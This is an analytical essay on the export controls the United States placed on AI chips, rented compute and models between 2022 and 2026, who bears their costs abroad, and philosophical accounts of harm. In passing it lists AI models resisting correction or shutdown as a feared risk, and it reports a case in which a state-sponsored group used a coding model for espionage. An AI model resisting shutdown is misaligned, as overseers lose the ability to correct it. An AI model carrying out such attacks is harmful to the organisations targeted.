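# Who should bear the costs of AI safety restrictions imposed on other countries

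## Which restrictions are at issue and which countries they exclude

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which countries may buy the chips used to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025 and 2026 its rules and orders also covered trained AI models and computing time rented over the internet. AI companies also hold back some of their own systems. Governments and companies defend these measures partly as protection against catastrophe, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help. Where this protection works, it benefits people almost everywhere, but the burden falls on fewer of them. A hospital group in Brazil or a start-up in Indonesia may have to wait for a licence, pay more for computing or go without, although neither country built the most capable models or voted on the rules.

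A *restricting state*, most often the United States, is one whose rules limit what other countries may buy or use. An *excluded country* is one whose access to AI chips or models is denied, capped or delayed by those rules.

### Chips, data centres, weights and hosted access

An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. A data centre houses thousands of these chips, wired together, and supplies them with power and cooling. The processing capacity the chips provide is called *compute*.

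Training a model takes a great deal of computing power. A new model is a structure written in code, and its outputs are meaningless. During training, a program feeds the model huge quantities of data and adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it, called *weights*, until the outputs become useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control office, treats the weights as the valuable part, because competitors can often find the rest in public documents or work it out. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines.

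Most users don't have a copy of the model's weights. They send requests to a model in its owner's data centre. This is *hosted access*, which also includes renting chips over the internet. In both cases, the owner keeps the model or the hardware and can cut the user off.

Chips are easier to withhold than any other input to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data and algorithms are easy to share, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can keep from a buyer. A few companies also dominate the design and fabrication of AI chips and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits; the best known are Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Under the "foreign direct product rule", US controls cover certain chips made abroad with American technology,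 software or tools, so a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Malaysian buyer can need a US licence.

The most capable models at any given time, called *frontier models*, come from an equally small group. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places their development mostly in the United States and China. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with less estimated compute than frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 per cent.

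This control has a gap because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and Chinese firms now publish strong models. British and American government institutes tested one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it beat every earlier open model at turning software flaws into working attacks. However, it reached the most severe outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of twenty. A country denied access to frontier models can therefore still use open ones, though they are weaker.

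### The danger, and the other motives

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 framework lists the US government's fears about advanced models. They could help untrained people make weapons of mass destruction, because a model trained on chemical or biological data can supply protocols and troubleshoot mistakes. They could also support cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the armed forces of hostile states. Schwab and colleagues add the risk that models could resist correction or shutdown. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding system to spy on roughly thirty organisations, and that the system did an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work.

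Some items on the list, such as better logistics for a rival army, are not catastrophes in the usual sense, because they worry the rival's opponents rather than everybody, as a pandemic would. The original 2022 controls mainly targeted China's military modernisation, but commercial interests also play a part. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which the rules are based, treats American technological leadership as a national security matter in itself. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, an exporter had to certify that the sale would delay no American customer's order and that shipments to China would not exceed half of what American users received (Federal Register, 2026). The rule also required security checks on buyers, which make sense as a safety measure, but the conditions on supply and quantity look more like a way to protect America's lead.

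Motives were still mixed in November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for that month's rule, couples national security with a commitment to promote American technology around the world. Firms have mixed motives too. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some developers' warnings about their own models also serve as publicity in an industry that needs enormous investment. A state that imposes restrictions partly to stay ahead has a weaker case for treating the whole cost to other countries as their share of a common defence.

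The difficult case is a restriction that is worth having but hurts people who did nothing to make it necessary. If a restriction protected nobody, the state imposing it should lift it, and there would be no costs to share. This section therefore assumes that a restriction does lower a real risk, though people dispute this with some reason. Woodward and Rogoyski trace much of the near-term cyber danger to how companies deploy and contain their models, which limiting foreign customers does little to change.

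### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in what they withhold and in who does the withholding.

| Withheld | By a state | By a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences, beginning in October 2022 | A chip designer turns down an order |
| Rented computing time | Licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from embargoed countries (November 2026) | A cloud company refuses a customer |
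| Model weights | Licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models (January 2025, never enforced) | A developer keeps its weights private, as most leading American developers do |
| Hosted models | The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | A developer opens a model to chosen partners only, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing |

Until 2026, American rules largely did not restrict the use of hosted models. The 2025 framework put no new limits on using even the strongest models through apps and programming interfaces. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented this as one of the framework's merits, since foreigners without the largest clusters of chips could still use what those clusters produced. The June 2026 order ended that access, but only for two models.

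For chips, the rules need a way to say which ones count as advanced. They use *total processing performance* (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. In practice one takes the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet and multiplies it by the bit length.

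Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast, so the product is the same. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance per square millimetre, since a buyer could otherwise combine several smaller chips. The January 2026 rule on China set its ceiling at 21,000, which is above the H200's TPP.

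The same unit can measure a whole data centre. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule applies when rented compute exceeds 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s, a small installation for frontier training.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the steps up to January 2025 in its framework. Details of the later steps come from the Federal Register, Woodward and Rogoyski, and Morrison Foerster.

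- October 2022: the United States requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China.
- October 2023: it extends the chip controls to further countries of concern and rewrites the thresholds in terms of TPP.
- October 2024: it offers approved data centres abroad a simpler route to controlled chips.
- December 2024: it adds high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips, and more chipmaking equipment.
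- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule introduces a worldwide licence requirement, country caps on chips and the first control on model weights.
- May 2025: the new administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: the United States begins to consider sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case.
- June 2026: it orders Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner its two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdraws them worldwide.
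- November 2026: a new rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, limits large-scale renting to companies from embargoed countries, and requires chip licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The restrictions have changed less consistently than a list of them suggests. Within one year, the United States created a way for China, the country its controls were written to contain, to obtain the H200 chip, and imposed a new licence requirement on five countries it does not regard as adversaries.

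### Four groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule divided the world into three legal groups, and the division remains useful although the United States never enforced it.

The embargoed rivals are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The US normally denies licence applications for exports to them, though it considers some chips for China case by case. The rule named eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, whose companies could generally buy the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. It capped imports by about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation. These *middle-tier countries*, which include Singapore, Brazil and Indonesia,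 are neither close allies nor embargoed rivals.

Most poor countries are in the same legal group, but their situation is different enough to warrant a fourth category. A cap has little effect on a country that could never have afforded to reach it. Such a country is more likely to lose out indirectly, because nobody builds a regional data centre in a neighbouring country, or because a hosted model becomes unavailable when hosted access was the only kind it could afford.

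Embargoed rivals have complaints too, but the restricting state can at least answer that it regards their armed forces and intelligence services as part of the danger. China also builds frontier models and so adds to whatever risk those models carry. Close allies usually give up little and share in the protection, but they can lose access too. In June 2026, their businesses and government users lost Anthropic's models without warning.

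Neither answer is available for middle-tier and poor countries. The case against selling to them freely rests mainly on *diversion*, the passing of controlled chips or computing time to a barred buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and diversion was again the stated reason for the licences imposed on the five countries in November 2026. Malaysia therefore faces a restriction because of what others might do on its territory. Most of these countries also have no frontier developer. According to Schwab and colleagues, even the more influential ones must govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax.

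The excluded countries also had little say in the rules. Anyone could comment on the 2025 framework, but it took legal effect four months before the comment deadline. The November 2026 rule applied from the day it was published, and the January 2026 rule on China was final from the start. Yet the US Bureau of Industry and Security has acknowledged that access is valuable. It wrote in 2025 that advanced models could widen access to healthcare, education and food, and that the world would not see their full benefits unless trusted organisations outside the United States could obtain the models or large numbers of chips.

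When a restriction on AI chips or models makes the world safer, who should bear the cost it imposes on countries that did little to create the danger and had no real say in the restriction? The candidates are the restricting state, the AI firms, all rich states together, everyone the restriction makes safer, and the excluded countries, which bear it by default if nobody else does.

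## What exclusion costs: the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule and what followed

A restriction costs a country the difference between what it has under the restriction and what it would have had without it. This is usually less than the gap between what the country has and what it needs. Many countries would own few AI chips even if the United States sold to everyone, because they lack the money to buy them or the electricity to run them. Measuring the cost this way separates the effects of the restriction from the effects of poverty. People disagree about the moral question of whether the same comparison should be used to decide if a country has been wronged.

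Suppose a country could pay for 80,000 chips but power only 60,000, and a foreign rule caps it at 50,000. The cap costs the country 10,000 chips, because the remaining 20,000 would have had no electricity anyway. If *a* is the number of chips a country can pay for, *e* the number it can power and *c* the cap, then

chips lost to the cap = min(*a*, *e*) − min(*a*, *e*, *c*),

where "min" picks the smallest number in the brackets. A country that can pay for and power 5,000 chips loses none to this cap.

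### Kinds of cost

Besides reducing the number of chips a country can get, a rule that limits supply lets whoever already holds chips there charge more to rent them out, so start-ups and hospitals pay higher prices. AI chips are expensive everywhere, so only the premium over what a similar buyer pays in an unrestricted country counts as a cost of the restriction. If a local data-centre owner collects part of that premium, that money stays in the country, and the country loses less than the start-up does.

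*Delay* is easy to overstate. If a data centre needs two years for its grid connection and six months for its chip licence, and the owner can pursue both at once, the licence adds no delay. But if the building is finished and lacks only chips, the owner loses income for every month spent waiting for the licence.

The announced sum overstates the cost of *lost investment*, because much of the money spent on an AI data centre buys imported equipment. When an investor goes elsewhere, the country loses the wages, taxes and local profits the project would have brought, minus what the same workers, land and electricity earn in their next best use. Projects that left because the grid was full don't count as losses from exclusion.

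*Compliance* costs cover lawyers, audits and customer checks beyond what a careful operator would do anyway. Much of this cost is the same for small and large companies, so it is a heavier burden on small ones. *Uncertainty*, unlike a cap, can do damage before a rule applies to anyone. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so investors who expect the rules to change ask for a higher return or wait.

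The last two kinds are the hardest to quantify. A country has *weaker security* if its banks and hospitals can't use the best models to find flaws in their software. Attackers can still use published Chinese models. A country with few security engineers would be exposed anyway, so only the added exposure counts. *Lost local skills* matter because engineers learn to run large clusters of chips by running them. If they emigrate or take other work, lifting the restriction doesn't bring them back.

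These categories overlap. A postponed data centre can appear as delay, lost investment and lost skills, so adding up all three would count some of the loss twice.

### The January 2025 rule

The AI Diffusion Rule is the best example of how such costs would arise, because it set numerical limits on what most of the world could buy. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, reproduces its provisions. Companies from the eighteen close allies could use an exception to the worldwide licence requirement. For countries that were neither allies nor embargoed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached its cap, and refuse them after that.

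The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. In chips, this depends on the model. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick at the time, has the same processing speed as the H200 but less memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

The same division translates the rule's other limits.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
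| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap after security assurances between governments, at most | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

The 50,000 was a total for the three years, and chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards it. It was the same for every capped country, so Singapore, with about six million people, could have had one H100 for every 120 of them, and Indonesia, with about 280 million, one for every 5,600. Most poor countries could not have come close to the cap. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s cost $1.5 billion, and at 700 watts each, they draw 35 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

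Richer middle-tier countries could import more chips than their national caps suggested. Orders under the small-order exception did not count towards the cap because they needed no licence. Large operators could also apply for special approval. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an approved company had its own allowance, separate from the host country's. A company based almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply for approval in one country at a time, with the limits in the last two rows of the table. A company from the United States or one of the eighteen allies could apply for a worldwide approval, which let it place up to a quarter of its AI computing power outside those nineteen countries, with up to 7 per cent in any single country outside them. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million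 H100s could therefore have put the equivalent of 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's whole national cap.

The rule limited who could own computing power in a middle-tier country more than it limited how much the country could host. It would have constrained local companies that wanted more than 1,700 chips a year but couldn't get approval. To be approved, a company had to meet US government security standards, with a yearly outside audit, no windows near the servers, and either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response. It also had to screen its staff for past work in Chinese government bodies or companies and report its chips to BIS twice a year. A locally approved company also needed an arrangement between its government and the US government that either could cancel.

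Some of these conditions would have been good practice anyway, and a bank or a ministry might have preferred a data centre that met them. Others would have had a lasting effect on local engineers' skills. Approved companies could run the most advanced closed models in middle-tier countries and adjust them within limits, but could not train such models there without permission. Engineers in Kuala Lumpur, for example, would have learned to operate frontier systems built elsewhere.

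The rule also created uncertainty. Licences for these chips would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four. BIS published no caps for the years after 2027, explaining that security needs and the industry were changing too fast. Anyone financing a data centre over ten or fifteen years would have had to guess the later caps.

The rule also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, and BIS would normally refuse if the recipient was based outside the United States and the eighteen allies. It exempted published weights, and closed models trained with less computation than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. A Brazilian hospital group that wanted to run a leading closed model on its own machines, to keep patient records in the building,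 could have expected BIS to refuse the licence. But few developers give customers in any country the weights of their best models, so this control alone would have made little difference to the hospital group.

The list of allies also divided countries that trade freely with each other. It included ten members of the European Union and left out the other seventeen, including Poland. A German company that bought chips under the exception for allies had to promise not to pass them on to a company based in Poland without American permission. Switzerland, India and the Gulf states were also left off the list.

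### Forecasts without measurements

The caps never applied to anyone. The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. That was also the deadline for public comments, of which BIS (2025) counts 67 in its official record of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the new licence requirements and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster, the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

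Every estimate of other countries' losses from the caps is therefore a forecast. It compares two futures that did not happen, one with the caps and one without, and depends on how many chips each country would otherwise have bought. A forecaster who projects that Indonesia would have installed 40,000 H100s by 2027 finds no loss from its cap, while one who projects 90,000 finds a loss of 40,000 chips, before counting any that approved companies would supply. The people best placed to make these projections have a stake in them. A chip maker that wants open markets has reason to project high demand, and a government defending its rule has reason to project that approved companies will make up for any chips the cap blocks. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the rule as simplifying licensing for large and small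 orders. It also calls it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", which is as much a commercial aim as a protective one.

Share prices and investment figures can show some effects of the announcement, but little about the effects of the caps. A share-price study would compare chip and cloud companies with the wider market in the days around 13 January 2025. It would measure investors' expectations about the profits of listed companies, most of them American, and miss any costs to organisations without shares, such as a public hospital in Brazil. It would also have to cover a very short period, because DeepSeek released its R1 model in China the same month and American chip shares fell sharply. Comparing new data-centre projects in the capped countries with those in the eighteen allies, before and after January 2025, would also show little, because BIS dropped the rule after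 only four months and projects of this size take longer than that to plan.

The rule imposed some costs even though it never applied. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's January briefing, advised companies to start assessing the rule and setting up compliance procedures at once, on the grounds that the policy concerns behind it would continue to motivate officials in the new administration. Companies that took the advice paid for preparations that most of them never needed.

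They then spent a year and a half without knowing what the law was, because BIS had stopped enforcing the rule but had not repealed it. Some exporters were no longer sure whether an older requirement covering chips for Chinese-owned companies operating outside China still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed that it did, in guidance dated 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance responded directly to confusion that the 2025 announcement had caused. The formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule came on 19 November 2026, in the same document that imposed the next restriction.

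### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the new rule replaces a worldwide system with two narrower controls. One requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement does not cover chips for companies that are based in the United States or have an American parent, if the exporter files reports.

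The other control applies to data centres anywhere in the world that rent out computing power. It requires a licence when chips totalling more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, will serve companies from embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster adds that separate sites count together if their operator runs them as one system. The control also applies after the sale, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to Chinese companies. BIS decides these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

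This second control changed a position that data-centre owners could have relied on. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that renting out computing capacity was not an export, a view BIS repeated in 2014. An operator in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, could therefore plan on renting to Chinese companies. Operators that already do so above the threshold now have ninety days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

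Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also look for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. Affected countries can comment until 19 January 2027, but their comments go to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

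The five countries are worse off than they would be in a free market, but better off in one respect than under the 2025 rule, because the national cap is gone. However, Morrison Foerster reports that the repeal removed a number of the rule's licence exceptions, and names the one for manufacturers as still in force. The small-order exception has therefore probably gone, so a Thai university that wants two hundred H100s would need a licence that it would not have needed under the 2025 rule.

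### Who bears the cost

The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power, and it does. Most of its other burdens fall on people it does not target, and who those people are depends largely on the American exemption.

A Malaysian company and an American company building next to each other in Johor would pay the same for land and electricity, and both would have to watch for Chinese customers. But the American company could import its chips without a licence, while the Malaysian company would have to apply for one and wait. A Japanese company would have to apply too, although Japan is a close US ally. A bank deciding which project to finance would notice the difference. American companies will probably take a larger share of the market as a result, although it is too early for data to show this.

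Total investment could hold up while Malaysia still bears a cost. An American-owned data centre employs local technicians and buys local electricity, but its profits go abroad and its owner is subject to US law. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. That figure is the size of the industry at risk, not an estimate of the loss. If the rule delayed $2 billion of investment by a year, and investors could have earned 8 per cent on it, the delay would cost about $160 million, part of which would fall on foreign owners. If the $2 billion never arrived, Malaysia would lose the local income from the project for as long as it would have run. Nobody can say which case is closer to the truth without data on licence times and refusals.

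Malaysia's government bears some of the cost directly, because it has to help enforce the rule. On 18 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data-centre operators to comply. The same day, he said Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports of chips and seeking clarification from Washington about the licences and services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for guidance and support for companies affected by the licences.

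*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that by 1 December Johari had told parliament that the authorities had no proper records of who was buying advanced chips in the country. He asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips. Malaysia thus faces possible penalties for tolerating evasion while it relies on the country that wrote the rule for the information it needs to find the evaders.

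Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim expressed concern about the restrictions but did not reject them. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. This condition does not appear in the summary of the November rule, and Anwar described it as part of ongoing talks. He would not agree to terms that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He also mentioned a US$15 billion project by Google and said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. His acceptance does little to show that the cost is small, because a government that depends on American investment may accept a large cost to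 keep it.

Singapore's response was more reserved. It was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). No official response from Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil had come to light by early December, two weeks after the rule took effect. Their silence could mean that these governments expect little harm or prefer to negotiate in private.

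American chip makers may lose sales to customers who can't get a licence, but as long as demand exceeds supply, they can sell the same chips to someone else. American cloud companies benefit from having fewer foreign competitors. Nobody has yet measured either effect for the November rule.

### Country M, an invented example

The real figures are missing, so this section uses an invented middle-tier country, *Country M*, which has a growing data-centre industry but no frontier developer. Another state limits Country M's access to advanced chips, which lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe for both countries. The amounts below are assumptions, in millions of dollars a year.

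| | Country M | Restricting state |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the restriction to M | −1,000 | |
| Value of the added safety | +200 | +5,000 |
| Extra sales by the restricting state's firms | | +500 |
| Balance | −800 | +5,500 |

The $1 billion includes only the cost added by the restriction, not the cost of whatever M would have gone without anyway because it lacked money or electricity. The value of safety is the most that each country would pay for the reduction in risk. A larger or richer population can pay more for the same protection, so the gap between $200 million and $5 billion does not mean that lives in M matter less or that M is in less danger.

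The $500 million in sales overstates the restricting state's gain, because sales are not profit. Some of these sales may also be business that M's own companies lost, in which case they account for part of M's $1 billion too. Without the $500 million, the restricting state is still $5 billion better off.

Together, the two countries gain $4.7 billion a year, or $4.2 billion if the sales bring the restricting state nothing. But M loses $800 million a year. If the restricting state paid M that amount every year, M would be as well off as before the restriction, and the restricting state would keep the entire joint gain.

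## Harming a country and failing to benefit it

The restricting state in the last example could pay Country M $800 million a year and still be better off, but that does not mean it owes M the money. Most moral views include a strict duty not to harm people and a weaker duty to help them. A driver who injures a cyclist generally has to pay for the treatment, while a bystander who could afford to pay may decline. The restricting state is more like the driver if the restriction harms M, and more like the bystander if it only leaves M without a benefit, in which case any payment to M is a gift.

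The same distinction shapes arguments about world poverty. In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* (2005), Patten describes a common view that rich countries owe the poor very little, because they do not cause poverty elsewhere and the duty to help is weak enough to leave to private charity. Some critics reply that severe need creates a strong duty to help, whoever caused it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues instead that rich countries do cause harm. On his view, as Risse notes in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* (2005), their duty is to correct an injustice rather than to assist.

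Philosophers developed their accounts of harm for people, not countries. In *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005), Pogge looks at how individuals fare, because something that raises a country's average income can impoverish most of its inhabitants. His example is Nigeria's oil revenue. Similarly, a chip restriction can cost a data-centre owner millions without affecting any patients, so "harm to a country" is best read as shorthand for harm to people who live there.

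### Four accounts of harm

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates the question of whether someone has suffered harm from the question of whether somebody else inflicted it. There are four main ways to decide whether someone has suffered harm:

- *Temporal*: they are worse off than they were before.
- *Counterfactual*: something happened without which they would have been better off.
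- *Entitlement*: they are worse off than they have a right to be.
- *Non-comparative*: they are in a bad state, whatever one compares it with.

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended an influential version of the counterfactual account in the 1980s. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the London School of Economics philosopher Adam Wingårdh still describes such accounts as dominant. The cost of a restriction, as measured in the previous section, is also a counterfactual comparison, so anyone who accepts this account will tend to treat a restriction's net cost to a country as the harm it does.

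Each account gives odd results in some cases. Suppose a doctor gives a patient who is about to recover a drug that delays her recovery. She is no worse off than she was the day before, yet something bad has happened to her. Unruh, who defends the temporal comparison, replies that the patient is still worse off than before she fell ill, and that the drug prolongs this harm. This reply fails for someone born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. Unruh therefore combines two accounts, so that people suffer harm if they are badly off or if they have lost well-being.

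The best-known defender of the non-comparative account is Seana Shiffrin, who understands harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. She holds that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds this strange. He argues that the billionaire would have suffered harm if a thief had taken the money, and that the theft would add a wrong to the loss without making it bigger.

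The counterfactual account has trouble when two causes would each have been enough. In one of Unruh's cases, Al breaks Tim's nose, but someone else would have broken it if Al had not. Restrictions can overlap in the same way. Suppose a government orders a developer to cut off foreign hospitals from its model on the day the developer already planned to do so. The hospitals would still have lost the model without the order, or without the developer's plan, so the counterfactual account implies that neither harmed them.

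### Batman's golf clubs

The philosopher Ben Bradley devised the most widely discussed objection to the counterfactual account. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. If Bradley is right, a government that meant to approve a sale of chips to Thailand has not harmed Thailand just by changing its mind.

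Hanna defends the account in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (2015). He points out that it does not count every missed benefit as a harm, because an event harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. If Batman decides not to give Robin the Batmobile, the decision need not harm Robin, since without it Batman might never have considered the gift and Robin would still have no Batmobile. By the same reasoning, the United States does not harm Chad by deciding not to give it ten thousand chips. The golf clubs are different because Robin was about to get them and would have had them if Batman had not changed his mind. Hanna adds that the Joker's meddling seems to harm Robin, and that it can do so only by changing Batman's mind, so if the meddling harms Robin, the change of mind does too.

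Hanna also discusses a test by Justin Klocksiem, another defender of the account, which depends on how close the better outcome was. People tend to see harm if it took an intervention to stop Robin from getting the clubs, and a failure to benefit if he would have needed an intervention to get them. The test applies well to chips. A Malaysian company with money, a finished building, a grid connection and a willing seller could buy them if no one intervened, so a state that forbids the sale is closer to the Joker than to Batman. A country that would need donors, a power station and trained engineers before it could use the chips would be far from having them even without export restrictions.

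*Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) gives a variation that is harder to answer. Batman has two sets of clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse one, but would otherwise have given him the better one. Robin is much happier than before, yet the counterfactual account implies that the gift harmed him. A government is in the same position if it lets Brazil buy last year's chips when it would otherwise have let Brazil buy this year's. Brazil may have reason to be disappointed, but it sounds odd to say that the sale harmed it.

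Hanna's defence also makes a finding of harm less important. Suppose Batman meant to give Robin a fortune but changed his mind. On the counterfactual account, this does Robin a great deal of harm, but Hanna denies that Batman therefore has an especially strong reason to give the gift. He treats the size of a harm as separate from the strength of the reason against causing it. Someone who follows him can say that a restriction harms Country M by $800 million a year, but cannot conclude from that alone that it breaches the strict duty not to harm.

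### Three countries

Three hypothetical countries face the same new restriction. One has never owned advanced chips. Another has a signed order for 10,000 of them and has already built the data centre. In the third, hospitals use a hosted model to read scans, and the restriction ends their access to it.

| Has the country suffered harm? | Never had the chips | Signed order | Hospitals already use a model |
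|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | No | Only through money already spent | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Only if it would have bought them | Yes, if the seller would have delivered | Yes, unless the service would have ended anyway |
| Entitlement | Only if it had a claim to them | Yes, if the order gave it a firm claim | Yes, if it had a claim to continued service |
| Non-comparative | Yes, if its people lack essentials | Probably not, if it is well off | Yes, if patients go without adequate care |

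The accounts differ least about the hospitals, but even there the result under the temporal account depends on which earlier date is used for comparison. Hospitals that adopted the model in 2025 are worse off than they were last month, though perhaps no worse off than in 2024. If they have since let their radiologists go, they are worse off than in 2024 too.

The accounts disagree more about the signed order. The country has as many chips as it had before, so on the temporal account the only harm is the money it has sunk into an empty building. On the counterfactual account, the harm is everything the chips would have earned or made possible, minus whatever the country can still get from other uses of its money. If the country is as rich as Singapore, there is probably no harm on Shiffrin's account, as with the billionaire.

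On the counterfactual account, the restriction harms a country without chips only by denying it chips it could have bought and powered. On the non-comparative account, its people may well be suffering harm, for instance because they live hours from a clinic. But they would live that far away even without the restriction, so the restricting state did not cause that harm.

### What could entitle a country to chips or models

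Applying the entitlement account requires specifying what a country has a right to. A contract is the simplest source of such a right, but sellers of controlled goods usually make delivery conditional on an export licence. If the government refuses the licence, the buyer loses nothing that the contract guaranteed.

Ordinary trade might give countries a wider claim. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* takes up the philosopher Aaron James's argument that trade must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. Strict rules on intellectual property can be fair between rich countries but unfair to poorer ones, and chip controls might be unfair in the same way. However, governments have long reserved the right to withhold the fastest computers. In the 1980s, according to the Cairo Review, the Reagan administration spent years debating whether India could buy an American supercomputer before licensing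 a mid-powered Cray. A buyer who knows this history can hardly assume that trade in AI chips will be free.

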